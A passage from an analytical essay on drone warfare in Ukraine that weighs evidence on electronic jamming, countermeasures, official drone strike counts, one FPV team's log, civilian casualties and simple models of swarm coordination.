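The counts are better for the Shahed and similar one-way attack drones. Ukraine's air force has sorted them into those it shot down and those it reported as "lost", meaning they did not reach their intended targets, supposedly because of electronic interference. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%* (2024) gives the Institute for the Study of War's comparison of these figures for two nights. The Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) covers ten weeks.

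| Period | Launched | Shot down | "Lost" | Share "lost" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | 105 | 78 | 23 | 22% |
| Night of 1–2 December 2024 | 110 | 52 | 50 | 45% |
| 1 March – 12 May 2025 | 7,974 | 4,188 | 2,785 | 35% |

The apparent sharp rise between October and December 2024 comes from comparing one night with another. The figure for spring 2025 is more reliable, and it would mean that more than a third of all the drones Russia launched went astray.

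Decoys make it hard to say how much damage this prevented. Russia launches cheap drones such as the Gerbera alongside its attack drones to draw fire. Anokhin (2026) estimates in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* that about 41 per cent of the long-range drones Russia launched in 2025 were decoys. If that share held in the spring, about 3,300 of the 7,974 drones were decoys, which is more than the number that went missing. Going by these numbers alone, all the missing drones could have been decoys, though that is very unlikely because jamming also affects drones with warheads.

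By Anokhin's figures, the share of Russia's long-range drones that hit something rose from 3.4 per cent in January 2025 to 17.3 per cent in December. Counting only drones with full warheads, he puts the December rate at 28 or 29 per cent. He attributes the rise partly to better navigation antennas that resist Ukrainian jamming, shorter flights to targets near the border, and cameras and modems that let operators steer the drones in flight. He considers the constant large numbers of drones, which wear down air defences, more important than any of these. His table counts every drone that did not hit as an interception, so the effect of jamming can't be separated from that of gunfire.

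By late 2026 jamming had become less useful against the newest drones. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports General Staff figures for one week in November, when Ukraine shot down 77 per cent of the jet-powered Shaheds and "neutralized" 91 per cent of the other drones. That left 255 jets and about 70 others, which implies totals of about 1,100 jets and 800 slower drones. The figures don't show how many of the 255 hit anything, since a jet that crashed in a field would also count as not shot down.

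Drones that guide themselves still get through the jamming over Kyiv. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, says that two "domes" of interference cover the capital, one blocking satellite navigation and the other radio control. He says the self-guided drones now strike "practically 'at random'". On 2 December 2026 an attack killed at least nine people and injured 49. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, reports him as also saying that jamming can neither shoot these drones down nor redirect them.

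A hit rate can't fully show how well jamming works, because a drone that misses its target can still do damage elsewhere. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* describes Ukraine as increasingly relying on jamming to make drones less accurate, since there are too many to intercept. That policy has worked if a drone misses a power station and lands in an empty field, but if it lands on a block of flats, the defenders have protected the grid and the drone has still hit the city.

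### Satellite-guided shells

The clearest measurement of jamming comes from artillery. The American Excalibur shell uses satellite signals to steer itself to a set of coordinates. Two confidential Ukrainian reports on such weapons reached American newspapers in 2024. The Excalibur data, as described by Kyiv Post, cover nearly 3,000 shells that Ukrainian crews fired from one type of American howitzer on three fronts in the nine months from December 2022.

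The share of shells with confirmed hits fell from 55 per cent in January 2023 to 7 per cent in July, according to Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*. The Japan Times (2024), reprinting a New York Times report, quotes two artillery commanders who said the army stopped using the shells.

The shell and the gun stayed the same while Russian jamming changed, so this is close to a before-and-after test, though targets and crews will have differed from month to month. Someone has to see a hit to confirm it, so if jamming also kept Ukrainian drones from watching where the shells landed, the true fall was smaller. But missing observers are unlikely to explain a nearly eightfold drop.

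Besides Excalibur, jamming affected the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb, according to the Japan Times, and rockets from the HIMARS launcher, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* describes leaked American documents indicating that Russian jamming might be affecting satellite-guided bombs. Laser-guided shells don't need a satellite signal, and Watling calls them invulnerable to jamming.

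The fall took about six months, so a weapon's first weeks in use can be a poor guide to its later performance. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst at RUSI, told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary", referring to both jammers and the weapons they disrupt.

### Jamming one's own side

A jammer affects every receiver tuned to its frequency, whichever side owns it. Both armies build drones from many of the same commercial parts, so a signal that stops Russian FPVs will often stop Ukrainian ones too. In 2023, *Meatgrinder* found that Russian crews rarely tried to avoid jamming their own side.

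Watling found in 2025 that Ukrainian assault units plan for the disruption their jamming causes to their own side. They jam heavily as the infantry moves in, to protect it from Russian drones and slow Russian targeting. This also makes their own FPV drones inefficient, so they use unguided artillery near the assault and drones further back. The planning can extend to a single platoon, whose vehicles may carry jammers that interfere with their own radios. Watling writes that units that fail to coordinate will inevitably disrupt their own side, which can cause an operation to fail.

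Drone pilots interfere with one another's signals even when nobody is jamming. Each analogue video signal takes up part of the radio spectrum, and two transmitters on the same frequencies disrupt each other's pictures. Organisers of civilian drone races rarely let more than eight pilots fly at once because the usual racing band has eight well-spaced channels. Front-line crews use more bands than racers do, but they share them with neighbouring units and the enemy.

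A brigade that doubles its stock of FPV drones can't necessarily fly twice as many at once over one village. Crews can take turns, work from different directions or spread out along the front, but a massed attack needs the drones to arrive together, and these methods prevent that. Radio crowding is one reason to want fewer pilots and more software, and it supports the case for swarms more than critics usually admit.

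### Drones that carry the attack

A jammer on a drone can get much closer to the receiver it is meant to disrupt. By the formula above, 1 W of jamming from 100 metres away is as strong as 100 W from a kilometre away, and hills are less likely to block a transmitter in the air. But a small drone has little battery power to spare, and its jammer sits a few centimetres from the receiver it needs for its own commands.

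In Russia's Leer-3 system, the standard example of electronic attack by drone, a crew in a truck directs Orlan-10 reconnaissance drones carrying equipment that can jam mobile-phone networks or imitate a phone mast. Imitating a mast lets the crew send text messages to nearby phones. Ukrainian soldiers in the Donbas were receiving demoralising messages years before the full-scale invasion, though it isn't possible to tell from a message which system sent it. Public accounts of Leer-3 cover its capabilities much better than its results.

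Beskrestnov, a well-placed expert, predicts in Euromaidan Press' *Russia is now losing 95% of its Shaheds to Ukrainian interception* that Russia will fit electronic warfare systems to the Shaheds themselves. A jammer among the attacking drones might hamper the interceptors, most of which need a radio link to a pilot.

Drones more often help to maintain a link. A relay drone receives the pilot's signal and retransmits it from closer to the attacking drone. In the worked example, a 1 W relay 1 km from the attacking drone would cut the jammer's advantage from 640 to 10. Watling found Ukrainian reconnaissance drones acting as relays and bomber drones placing relays on the ground. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian developers have introduced fibre-optic FPV drones that repeat signals for other drones, which reportedly extends their reach to as much as 60 km. A relay drone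 adds an extra aircraft that must stay up for the whole attack, and everything that depends on it fails if an interceptor finds it.

Decoys attack the defender's sensors by giving them false targets. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025), a Canadian university study, describes drones made from cheap materials that force Ukraine to use up costly air defences. Anokhin adds that some film and some carry a small explosive charge. A Ukrainian crew that sees forty dots on its radar may have to treat them all as real.

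Jamming also reveals the jammer's position. Some of the one-way drones that Watling describes navigate by detecting their target's transmissions, so a powerful jammer can guide them to itself. This may be partly why Ukrainian units have largely moved from big dedicated vehicles to scattered antennas and power units with parts that crews can quickly replace.

### Ways around jamming and what they cost

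In frequency hopping, the pilot's radio and the drone's receiver switch channels together in an order that the jammer doesn't know. Suppose they use a hundred channels. A jammer that has to cover them all puts only a hundredth of its power on the channel in use, and the ratio of 640 falls to 6.4. The drone is still vulnerable, but a better antenna or a nearer relay may then be enough to keep the link. Hopping takes up more spectrum, which disturbs everyone else who uses those channels. It also works better for short commands than for video, which needs much more bandwidth. Jammer crews respond by studying the new signals, and Secret expects his soldiers to identify unfamiliar ones and devise countermeasures without waiting for help.

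Drones controlled through fibre-optic cable need no radio link. Washington Examiner's *How drone warfare developed in Ukraine in 2025* traces Russia's mass use of such drones to its campaign to retake the Kursk region, after which they spread along the whole front. The cable adds weight and can snag, and Watling found that Russian forces can still detect and strike pilots who use it. Even so, Russian developers have been fitting cable to cheaper drones, and the Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian forces want more fibre-optic drones to intercept Ukrainian heavy bombers.

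Sources disagree about how far fibre-optic cable has made jamming obsolete. Captain Ihor Shuty, who commands an electronic-warfare company in Ukraine's 56th brigade, argues in Fragments' *The "Waiters" Are Everywhere, Trench Electronic Warfare and Mortars Are Dying Out* that jammers at the front have rapidly become less useful. The estimate that 70–80 per cent of drones can still be jammed supports the opposite view. Both could be right if Russian units concentrate their fibre-optic drones where they most want to break through. Trench jammers there would be nearly useless against the drones that matter most, but jammers elsewhere would still work against most drones.

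Drones can also navigate without satellites. Inertial navigation adds up the drone's measured accelerations to estimate its position, but small errors grow quickly. A constant error of a hundredth of a metre per second squared puts a drone 1.8 km off course after ten minutes. Developers therefore add cameras that track how the ground moves beneath the drone, or sensors that compare the height of the terrain with a stored map. Cameras work less well in fog, in darkness and over flat snow. Watling found that Ukrainian units consider the success rate of one-way drones that combine such methods low, though he thinks large numbers of them are useful for locating air defences and using up their interceptors.

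Another approach is to keep the satellite signal and block the interference. The antennas that Anokhin mentions have 16 elements, and the receiver combines their signals so that it picks up very little from the direction of a jammer. Defenders then need jammers in more places. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), an American group that lobbies for more missile defence, says Shaheds with such antennas, satellite internet links or fibre-optic cable are pushing defenders back towards expensive ways of shooting them down. The group has an interest in that conclusion, but Beskrestnov's account of Kyiv supports it.

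Terminal guidance is another countermeasure to jamming, since software can finish an attack after the radio link has failed. All these countermeasures make a drone heavier, more expensive or less accurate, so a jammer that stops few drones may still have forced the enemy to accept these drawbacks.

### Links between drones

The links between drones in a swarm, which ordinary drones lack, are harder to jam than the link to a distant pilot. Suppose two drones 100 metres apart exchange messages at 0.1 W, with the same 10 W jammer a kilometre away. The jammer has 100 times the power, but it is ten times as far away and signal strength falls with the square of distance, so the jamming is only as strong as the message. By comparison, the jamming was 640 times as strong as the pilot's signal, which was sent at 1 W from 8 km away. The messages between drones can also be short. Drones that report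 their positions and claim targets need far less spectrum than drones that each send video to a pilot, so they can hop over many channels without crowding each other out. This gives some support to Bates and Quick, whose imagined swarm wins because its short links survive.

The drones lose this advantage if they spread out to a kilometre apart, which brings the ratio back up to 100. The ratio also reaches 100 if they stay close together but fly within 100 metres of the jammer. A microwave weapon can also bring down many drones at once if they fly close together.

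Jamming has encouraged Russian developers to begin linking drones to one another. CEPA's *How Russian Drone Developers Outpace the West* describes modems that relay an operator's control from one long-range drone to the next, deep into Ukrainian airspace, despite intense jamming. Operators can also follow each drone's position and estimate where air defences are from where drones disappear. These drones share information, unlike those in a salvo, but the operator still makes the decisions, so this is closer to group control than to a swarm.

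Fibre-optic cable is the surest protection against jamming for a single drone, but it does not suit swarms well. Each drone's cable runs back to the ground, so the drones can cooperate only through a computer on the ground, unless they also carry radios that can be jammed.

Designers also have to decide what the drones do when the links fail. If each drone continues to its last assigned target, the swarm becomes a salvo. If the drones wait for the links to return, a defender may be able to hold them in the air, as Secret's unit does with single drones. They could instead watch each other with cameras, as Dullerud imagines, but smoke, darkness and bad weather would hamper the cameras.

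## What strike counts and unit logs show

Jamming stops many small drones, but by every recent estimate small drones still cause most of Russia's losses in Ukraine. People arguing over whether drones are overrated or have changed war tend to quote whichever of these facts supports their view. Both facts are reasonably well supported, but they rest on very different kinds of counts.

Ukrainian officials count filmed strikes. Watling and Reynolds gathered estimates for RUSI from the brigades they visited. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, kept statistics on his own team's flights. Analysts and newspapers often give a range without saying where it comes from. The United Nations counts civilian casualties, and its monthly totals are minimums because they include only those its monitors have verified.

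### How Ukraine counts a hit

Ukraine's official count includes only strikes recorded on video. The crew records the hit in DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to share battlefield information, and Brave1, a government body that promotes defence technology, checks it. The crew's unit then earns points, which it can exchange for drones, jammers and ground robots on Brave1 Market, an online marketplace. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026) reports that, by this count, drones killed or wounded about 302,000 Russian soldiers between 1 January and 25 October. Full-month totals ranged from 26,204 in February to 33,989 in March.

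Robert Brovdi commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's drone branch. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine’s drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*, reports his view that the true toll is higher than the count because his pilots count only what DELTA can verify. A filmed hit is better evidence than a commander's guess, but this rule must leave out some real casualties. The branch's own totals are rising quickly, from 13,468 Russian soldiers hit in September to 16,796 in October and 20,002 in November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026).

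Other errors push the count up. A soldier who falls and lies still may be dead, wounded or playing dead. Two crews may film hits on the same man. The ministry has described what is evidently the same March total as soldiers "killed or wounded" in one release and "killed or seriously wounded" in another, and the difference could be a good many lightly wounded men. Points also give crews a reason to claim every doubtful hit, and the body that checks the claims has the same name as the shop where units spend the points. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans found that Ukrainian analysts thought drones had destroyed only about half as many artillery pieces as people publicly claimed.

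The weather changes the count too. On 13 November, Russian troops attacked through fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*, reports that the drone branch counted 437 soldiers hit that day, down more than a third from 688 the day before, although Russian soldiers were advancing in the open. Either the drones hit fewer of them or the crews could not film the results, and two days of counts are not enough to tell which.

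The biggest distortion in the official count is that it favours drones over other weapons, because drone strikes are easier to confirm on video. An FPV drone films its own approach, and a second drone often films the explosion. An artillery hit is counted only if a drone happens to be watching and the picture is clear. Kabachynskyi (2026), a writer for UNITED24 Media, accepts that nobody can precisely identify the result of every artillery strike or fully verify casualties from small-arms fire.

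### Why most drones can miss and still do most of the damage

The best-known figures come from a paper Watling and Reynolds published in February 2025. They reported that 60–80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones missed their targets, but that small drones accounted for 60–70 per cent of the Russian vehicles, guns and other equipment damaged or destroyed.

FPV drones can miss on most flights and still account for most Russian equipment losses, because the share of losses counts only damaged equipment and leaves out the flights that missed. Suppose that crews on one stretch of front fly 1,000 FPV drones in a month and 70 per cent of them miss, leaving 300 hits. If one hit in four damages a vehicle or gun that nothing else has damaged, drones account for 75 systems. If artillery, mines and missiles together damage another 40, the drones' share is 75 out of 115, or 65 per cent.

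If the gunners get twice as many shells and the other weapons damage 80 systems instead of 40, the drones' share falls to 48 per cent, although the drones perform exactly as before. Ukrainian artillery was short of shells for much of 2024, especially in the early months, when the US Congress held up an aid package. Some of the drones' share in early 2025 therefore reflects limits on artillery fire. An army with ample shells should expect a lower share from the same drones flown by equally skilled pilots.

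The two figures also cover different machines. The miss rate is for FPV drones alone, while the share of losses is for all small drones, including reusable bombers and quadcopters. Jajcay points out that the popular figure of 60–70 per cent for casualties also blurs this distinction, though he thinks it is probably about right. FPV drones could miss even more often than Watling and Reynolds found without reducing the total share of losses much, if the bombers did well.

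The ministry's *“Army of Drones Bonus” program delivers results* reports 819,737 video-confirmed strikes in 2025. Molloy's figure of more than 200,000 drones used up a month comes to at least 2.4 million for the year. That is roughly one confirmed strike for every three drones, which is within the 20–40 per cent hit rate that Watling and Reynolds imply. The agreement is partly luck, because a bomber drone can make many strikes before Ukraine loses it, which raises the ratio, while the 2.4 million includes camera drones that never attacked anything, which lowers it.

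### One team's log

The best public record of why individual flights fail is *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025). Interviews and official totals can't show this. Jajcay, a former Slovak army officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in one of the hardest-fought parts of the Donbas and collected statistics as he went.

He counted a sortie as a success only if the drone flew all the way to the target, identified it correctly and hit it, and the warhead exploded. By that standard, 43 per cent of the team's sorties succeeded. This figure leaves out missions that commanders requested but the team declined because of weather, faults or interference. Including them lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 per cent, which implies that the team declined between 43 and 115 missions for every 100 it flew.

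At least a quarter of the drones could not take off because of a technical fault, most often in the radio receiver or the video transmitter. Crews usually discovered the fault while preparing to launch. Sometimes a software update fixed it, and many of the drones that could not be fixed were used for spare parts. If 25 of every 100 drones delivered stay on the ground and 43 per cent of the others hit their targets, about 32 of the 100 score a hit.

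| What the hits are divided by | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sorties flown | 43% |
| Drones delivered to the team (worked out from the fault rate) | about 32% |
| Missions requested, including those declined | 20–30% |

All three rates describe the same team over the same six months, so a seller of FPV drones could accurately quote the top row and a seller of mortars the bottom one. The two lower rows agree fairly well with Watling and Reynolds, whose interviewees may not all have counted sorties the same way.

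Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 per cent of sorties. Jajcay thinks that figure could have been lower, because commanders sometimes insisted on flights when Russian jammers were almost certainly working near the target. In about 10 per cent of sorties, the drone hit the target but the warhead did not explode. Ukrainian jamming that started without warning caused about 3 per cent of sorties to fail, and interference from other drones caused at least another 3 per cent to fail. These failures and the successful strikes together account for roughly 90 per cent of sorties.

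Only about 10 per cent is left for flat batteries, trees, power lines and plain misses. That looks low, since Jajcay writes that even experienced pilots routinely miss and crash. Perhaps the percentages are rounded, or some flights that failed for several reasons were recorded as jamming. The rough pattern is still useful. Better factories could fix duds and dead receivers, and better coordination could reduce losses to friendly jamming. Most of the remaining failures depend on the enemy.

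### The second hit

Jajcay observed that in the great majority of sorties, the FPV drone finished off a target that another weapon had already struck successfully, usually a mortar or a munition dropped by a reusable drone. Fewer than 10% of missions involved something only an FPV drone could do, such as a precise strike on a target that nothing else could reach.

A truck that a mortar has already stopped is easier to hit than a moving one, so the 43 per cent figure probably overstates the drone's effectiveness. Hits on vehicles that are already disabled may also inflate the drones' share of losses. If a mortar disables a truck and an FPV drone then burns it, the clearest video shows the drone strike. It is unknown how often the official count credits only the drone in such cases. But if Jajcay's team was at all typical, mortars contributed to some of the losses that officials attribute to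 drones.

He attributes the habit to commanders having FPV drones on hand, not paying for them and thinking about the immediate mission. It reflects how one set of commanders used the drone, so it is weak evidence of what the drone could do under different orders.

Records from one team in one sector can show that something happens, and can reveal a cause that a national total would hide, but they can't establish the average for the front. Jajcay does not give the number of sorties. If his 43 per cent came from 100 sorties, the team's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 33 to 53 per cent because of chance alone. With 400 sorties, the range would narrow to about 38 to 48. Differences between teams are probably larger than either range. Pilots in a quiet sector with little jamming could do much better than his team, which flew through a Ukrainian winter with 14 hours of darkness a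 day and few night cameras.

The log is also getting old. Jajcay left before fibre-optic drones became common and never flew one. He reports that a model with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a similar radio-controlled one, and that several pilots he spoke to resisted using fibre-optic drones. A fibre-optic team in 2026 would log almost no losses to jamming, and probably more drones lost to snagged cables.

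### Mortars and artillery

Jajcay concludes that if a NATO army asked him whether to buy FPV drones, he would probably say no and recommend well-trained mortar crews with plenty of ammunition.

Jajcay puts the materials for one FPV sortie at about $500, against less than $100 for a mortar shell, but the cost per hit may be similar. At a 43 per cent success rate, a successful drone strike costs about $1,160. At $100 a shell, a mortar crew is cheaper only if it needs eleven shells or fewer to hit the same target. Jajcay does not say how many shells the neighbouring mortar crews fired per hit. These figures also leave out the crews, and training and protecting them costs far more than either munition. He reports that a basic Ukrainian pilot's course takes about five weeks and that becoming highly proficient can take months.

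The mortar has a clearer advantage in speed. Jajcay reports that a good mortar crew can put shells on a target in under five minutes, while his drone team needed about fifteen from request to strike when everything went well. His team sometimes waited half an hour for a free radio frequency because as many as a dozen drone teams shared a handful of them. Mortars can also fire in darkness, in wind and under jamming.

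The case for drones rests on their range and the ability to steer them. Jajcay can't remember striking any target that mortars could not have reached, but the fighting has since spread out. The heaviest mortars in common use fire about 7 km, well short of the outer edge of the kill zone. Mortars can't replace drones beyond that range, though artillery may be able to. By early 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry was planning to award more points for longer-range strikes, to encourage crews to hit supply routes and enemy drone pilots further back.

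In Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*, Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at RUSI, similarly warns Western armed forces against depending on drones, given the problems Ukraine has had with them. He also objects to the belief among senior officers, politicians and journalists that older ways of fighting are out of date. Bronk and Jajcay are advising armies that can choose between drones and other weapons. Ukraine's reliance on drones grew partly from a shortage of shells, so it is weak evidence that a richer army should give up artillery. It is also weak evidence that drones do little, since Ukraine has held most of the front with them.

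### What the 2026 percentages are percentages of

The share attributed to drones has risen since Watling and Reynolds published their figure. In January 2026 a statement from the President of Ukraine attributed more than 80 per cent of enemy targets destroyed to drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 35,000 confirmed russian losses* attributes 33,988 of the Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in March to drones and 1,363 to artillery, so drones account for 96 per cent of the combined total. In June, *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, attributed 75–85 per cent of casualties in the front-line kill zone to drones. The Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news outlet, attributes around 80 per cent of all battlefield casualties to small drones.

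| Source | Drones' share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Watling and Reynolds, February 2025 | 60–70% | Russian systems damaged and destroyed |
| President of Ukraine, January 2026 | more than 80% | enemy targets destroyed |
| Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, March 2026 | 96% | Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded, on video |
| Horowitz and colleagues, June 2026 | 75–85% | casualties in the kill zone |
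| Kyiv Independent, 2026 | around 80% | all battlefield casualties |

Each row of the table has a different denominator, so the figures do not show a climb from 60 to 96 per cent in about a year. "Targets" is the loosest of these denominators. Of the 819,737 strikes in the official total for 2025, nearly 240,000 were on soldiers, 62,000 on light vehicles, 29,000 on heavy vehicles and 32,000 on other drones. More than half were in categories that the ministry did not list. A tank and a Russian quadcopter each count as one target, so the share can rise because pilots hit more small targets.

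The ministry's 96 per cent is the least reliable of the five as a measure of what kills soldiers, because it is biased towards filmed strikes. Ukrinform's *Zelensky* quotes the president describing the 1,363 as the result of "artillery and other strikes". If so, all the shells, mines, bombs and rifles on the front together accounted for less than 4 per cent of confirmed Russian casualties in March, which is hard to believe when both armies still fire artillery every day.

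Ukraine's General Staff publishes a broader estimate of Russian killed and wounded that does not depend on video. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* (2026) gives the total as 449,404 for January to November 2026, including 68,104 in November, which leaves 381,300 for the first ten months. The 302,000 soldiers that drones hit by 25 October are 79 per cent of that ten-month total, or about 81 per cent if drones kept hitting soldiers at the same rate for the last six days of October. This is close to the figures from Horowitz and colleagues and the Kyiv Independent, but all of these may draw on overlapping Ukrainian data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

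From January to September, filmed drone hits equalled about 84 per cent of the General Staff's estimate. In October, if the daily rate of the first 25 days held for the whole month, they equalled only about 63 per cent. The percentage fell because the estimate jumped to 54,400, a record at the time, while drones hit soldiers at only a slightly higher rate than in most earlier months. Other weapons may have done more of the killing as Russian attacks grew, verification may have lagged, or the estimate may have become more generous. The published figures don't show which of these happened.

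At the end of October, Ukrinform's *Сили безпілотних систем за жовтень можуть дати 40% усіх ліквідацій противника* (2026) reported a forecast that the Unmanned Systems Forces alone might account for 40 per cent of that month's eliminations. The branch's final October count of 16,796 is 31 per cent of the General Staff's estimate, so the forecast was either too high or based on a smaller total.

Horowitz and colleagues give no source for their range, and their choice of denominator partly determines the result. They count only casualties in the kill zone, which analysts define by where drones operate, so drones will naturally cause most of the casualties there. The calculation excludes people killed further back by missiles, glide bombs and long-range artillery.

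Even with these reservations, drones seem to account for around three-quarters of Russian casualties in 2026, and the share was probably lower in early 2025. Drones flown by a pilot caused nearly all of them. None of the sources lists attacks by coordinated groups of drones separately, but the ministry's 2025 awards to its units suggest there were few. The awards had categories for fibre-optic drones, ground robots, reconnaissance and strikes beyond 20 km, among others, but none for swarms.

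### Civilians under piloted drones

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine recorded at least 372 civilian deaths and 1,981 injuries in October 2026, the highest October total since the full-scale invasion began, according to its *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). *У жовтні 2026 року російські атаки забрали життя щонайменше 372 цивільних* (2026), on the Ukrainian site h.ua, breaks the mission's figures down by weapon. The bottom row is the remainder after subtracting the other three.

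| Weapon, October 2026 | Killed | Injured | Share of casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 | 55% |
| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 | 19% |
| Guided aerial bombs | 92 | 331 | 18% |
| Everything else | 35 | 162 | 8% |

EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026) reports that short-range drones killed or injured 562 people that month, 23 per cent of all civilian casualties. UN monitors had described short-range drones as the most dangerous weapon for civilians in early 2025. These drones no longer rank first, mainly because long-range attacks have become so much worse. Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026), which carries a UN news report, notes that more civilians died in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

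Short-range drones, unlike most long-range ones, almost always have a pilot watching the target on a screen. The Institute for the Study of War based its 2026 study of Russian FPV strikes on that fact. Its researchers collected statements from Ukrainian local officials, prosecutors, police and emergency services between August and December 2025, and kept only those that specified an FPV drone and a civilian target. They found 117 strikes, 47 of them in Kharkiv region and 27 in Donetsk region. Most hit civilian cars, buses, motorcycles and other vehicles on roads. Others hit homes, ambulances, fire crews, aid convoys and people on foot.

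The researchers call this an illustrative sample, and it is clearly incomplete. It includes only one strike in Kherson region, though the Institute has seen substantial evidence of many more there. It also can't be used to estimate what fraction of Russian FPV strikes hit civilians, because nobody knows the total number of strikes, and Russia made around two million FPV drones in 2025. The sample does show that the practice extends beyond the Kherson riverbank, where most of the reporting on what people there call a "human safari" has come from.

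In October 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian short-range drone strikes in front-line areas were part of a deliberate, coordinated policy and had "created a coercive environment compelling thousands to flee". It concluded that the strikes amounted to the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer of population. The Institute also sees a military motive, because empty villages are easier for Russian infantry to infiltrate.

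One argument for piloted drones is that a clear view of the target should make strikes more careful. A gunner 15 km away can't see who is in a car, but an FPV pilot can follow the car and turn away at the last moment. The Institute accepts this in principle, but also infers from it that a pilot who can see a bus and hits it anyway probably meant to.

The inference is good but not certain, because pilots often see a worse picture than the released videos suggest. Jajcay's drones had cheap analogue transmitters, and few had cameras that worked in the dark. They tended to lose their radio connection close to the ground, where identification matters most, and pilots sometimes pointed the drone at the target and let it coast. Some strikes on civilian cars will be mistakes by pilots who saw a grey shape on a road that soldiers also use. Crews can also make confident errors with clear pictures,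 as American crews did after watching a Syrian base for two days.

Mistakes do not explain the whole pattern, however. The Russian drone unit Fobos, which operates near Kherson, has warned residents on its Telegram channel that any vehicle in the kill zone is "a legitimate target". Russian military bloggers similarly cite a "red zone" to justify strikes on anyone who moves. One with more than 50,000 subscribers posted footage of an attack on a civilian outside their home and mocked the victim, which would be unlikely if the attack had been an accident.

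The best test would compare two armies that fly similar drones with similar cameras. UN figures that the Institute cites allow a rough version of this comparison. In January 2025, 95 per cent of the civilian harm from short-range drones occurred in Ukrainian-held territory, although the two sides had roughly equal numbers of drones. UN monitors can't work freely in Russian-occupied areas, so they probably miss some victims there, and the number of civilians living near the front may differ between the two sides. Those problems would have to be enormous to explain a ratio of nineteen to one. If the cameras are alike, the difference must come mostly from the orders pilots receive and what happens to them when they break the rules.

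Video has one protective effect because footage that crews record to prove a hit can later be used to prove a crime. Prosecutors have far more such footage from this war than from any earlier one. How much it deters pilots depends on whether they expect to be tried.

The Geneva talks are about weapons that attack without a human decision. A rule requiring such a decision would not have prevented these strikes, because in each one a person was looking at the target and chose to continue the attack.

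## What models and trials show about swarms

Piloted drones did nearly all the damage that Ukrainian officials have counted, so most evidence about swarms comes from calculations, war games and trials. An uncoordinated salvo can also put many drones over a target, so the case for a swarm depends on what coordination adds.

### What coordination adds

Suppose 40 drones attack 20 equally valuable targets and each drone has a 30 per cent chance of hitting, which is within the range of hit rates that crews in Ukraine have reported. One hit per target is enough, so further hits are wasted.

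If 40 drones each pick one of 20 targets at random and have a 30 per cent chance of hitting it, the chance that a given drone hits a particular target is 0.3 ÷ 20, or 1.5 per cent. The chance that all 40 miss that target is 0.985^40, about 55 per cent. On average, the drones therefore hit about 45 per cent of the targets, or 9.1 of the 20.

A planner can improve on this without any communication between the drones by assigning two to each target before take-off. The chance that both miss is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, so the average rises to 10.2 hits.

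The best a swarm could do is check the result of every attack and send the next drone only at a target that is still intact. Each hit would then be on a different target, so 40 drones with a 30 per cent chance each would hit 12 targets on average.

| How the drones choose targets | Targets hit at 30% reliability | Targets hit at 60% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.1 | 14.1 |
| Two per target, planned beforehand | 10.2 | 16.8 |
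| Reassigned after each observed result | 12.0 | 19.9 |

Drones that choose targets at random score 14.1 hits if their reliability doubles from 30 to 60 per cent, more than the 12 hits a perfectly coordinated swarm scores at 30 per cent. A planner who sends two drones to each target could match the swarm by raising reliability to about 37 per cent, or by sending 52 drones instead of 40. At $500 each, the 12 extra drones cost $6,000, or $150 for each of the original 40. If the radios and software for a swarm add more than that to the price of each drone, buying more simple drones is cheaper, provided that someone is available to fly them.

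Reassignment also needs spare drones to help. With 20 drones and 20 targets, sending one drone to each target gives six hits on average, and perfect reassignment gives the same.

Coordination among the drones helps much more when one target matters most. To be 97 per cent sure of destroying a particular radar with these drones, a planner has to send ten at it. A swarm that checked the result after each attempt would have the same chance of destroying it but use about three drones on average, leaving about seven for other targets. However, a person can make the same check, and Russian crews already watch one Lancet hit or miss before they send another.

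The calculation leaves out searching. Drones that share what they have seen can avoid searching the same wood twice, and this may be where coordination helps most. The calculation also assumes that the drones fail independently, but a jammer near the target may stop all of them, and reassigning drones to that target would then waste them.

### Arriving together

Suppose next that defenders can engage only 10 drones at once and stop 80 per cent of those. If 40 drones arrive one at a time, the defenders engage every one and 8 get through. If all 40 arrive together, the defenders stop 8 of the 10 they engage and 32 get through, an effect called saturation.

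Saturation depends on timing, which a synchronised plan can provide without a swarm. The "blind ballet" that Dullerud describes to AFCEA could achieve it, as could a group of pilots who agree on a time, if they had enough radio channels. Militarnyi's Veselov describes Russia's raids as overloading detection with decoys and varied routes and altitudes, though the drones generally follow assigned routes.

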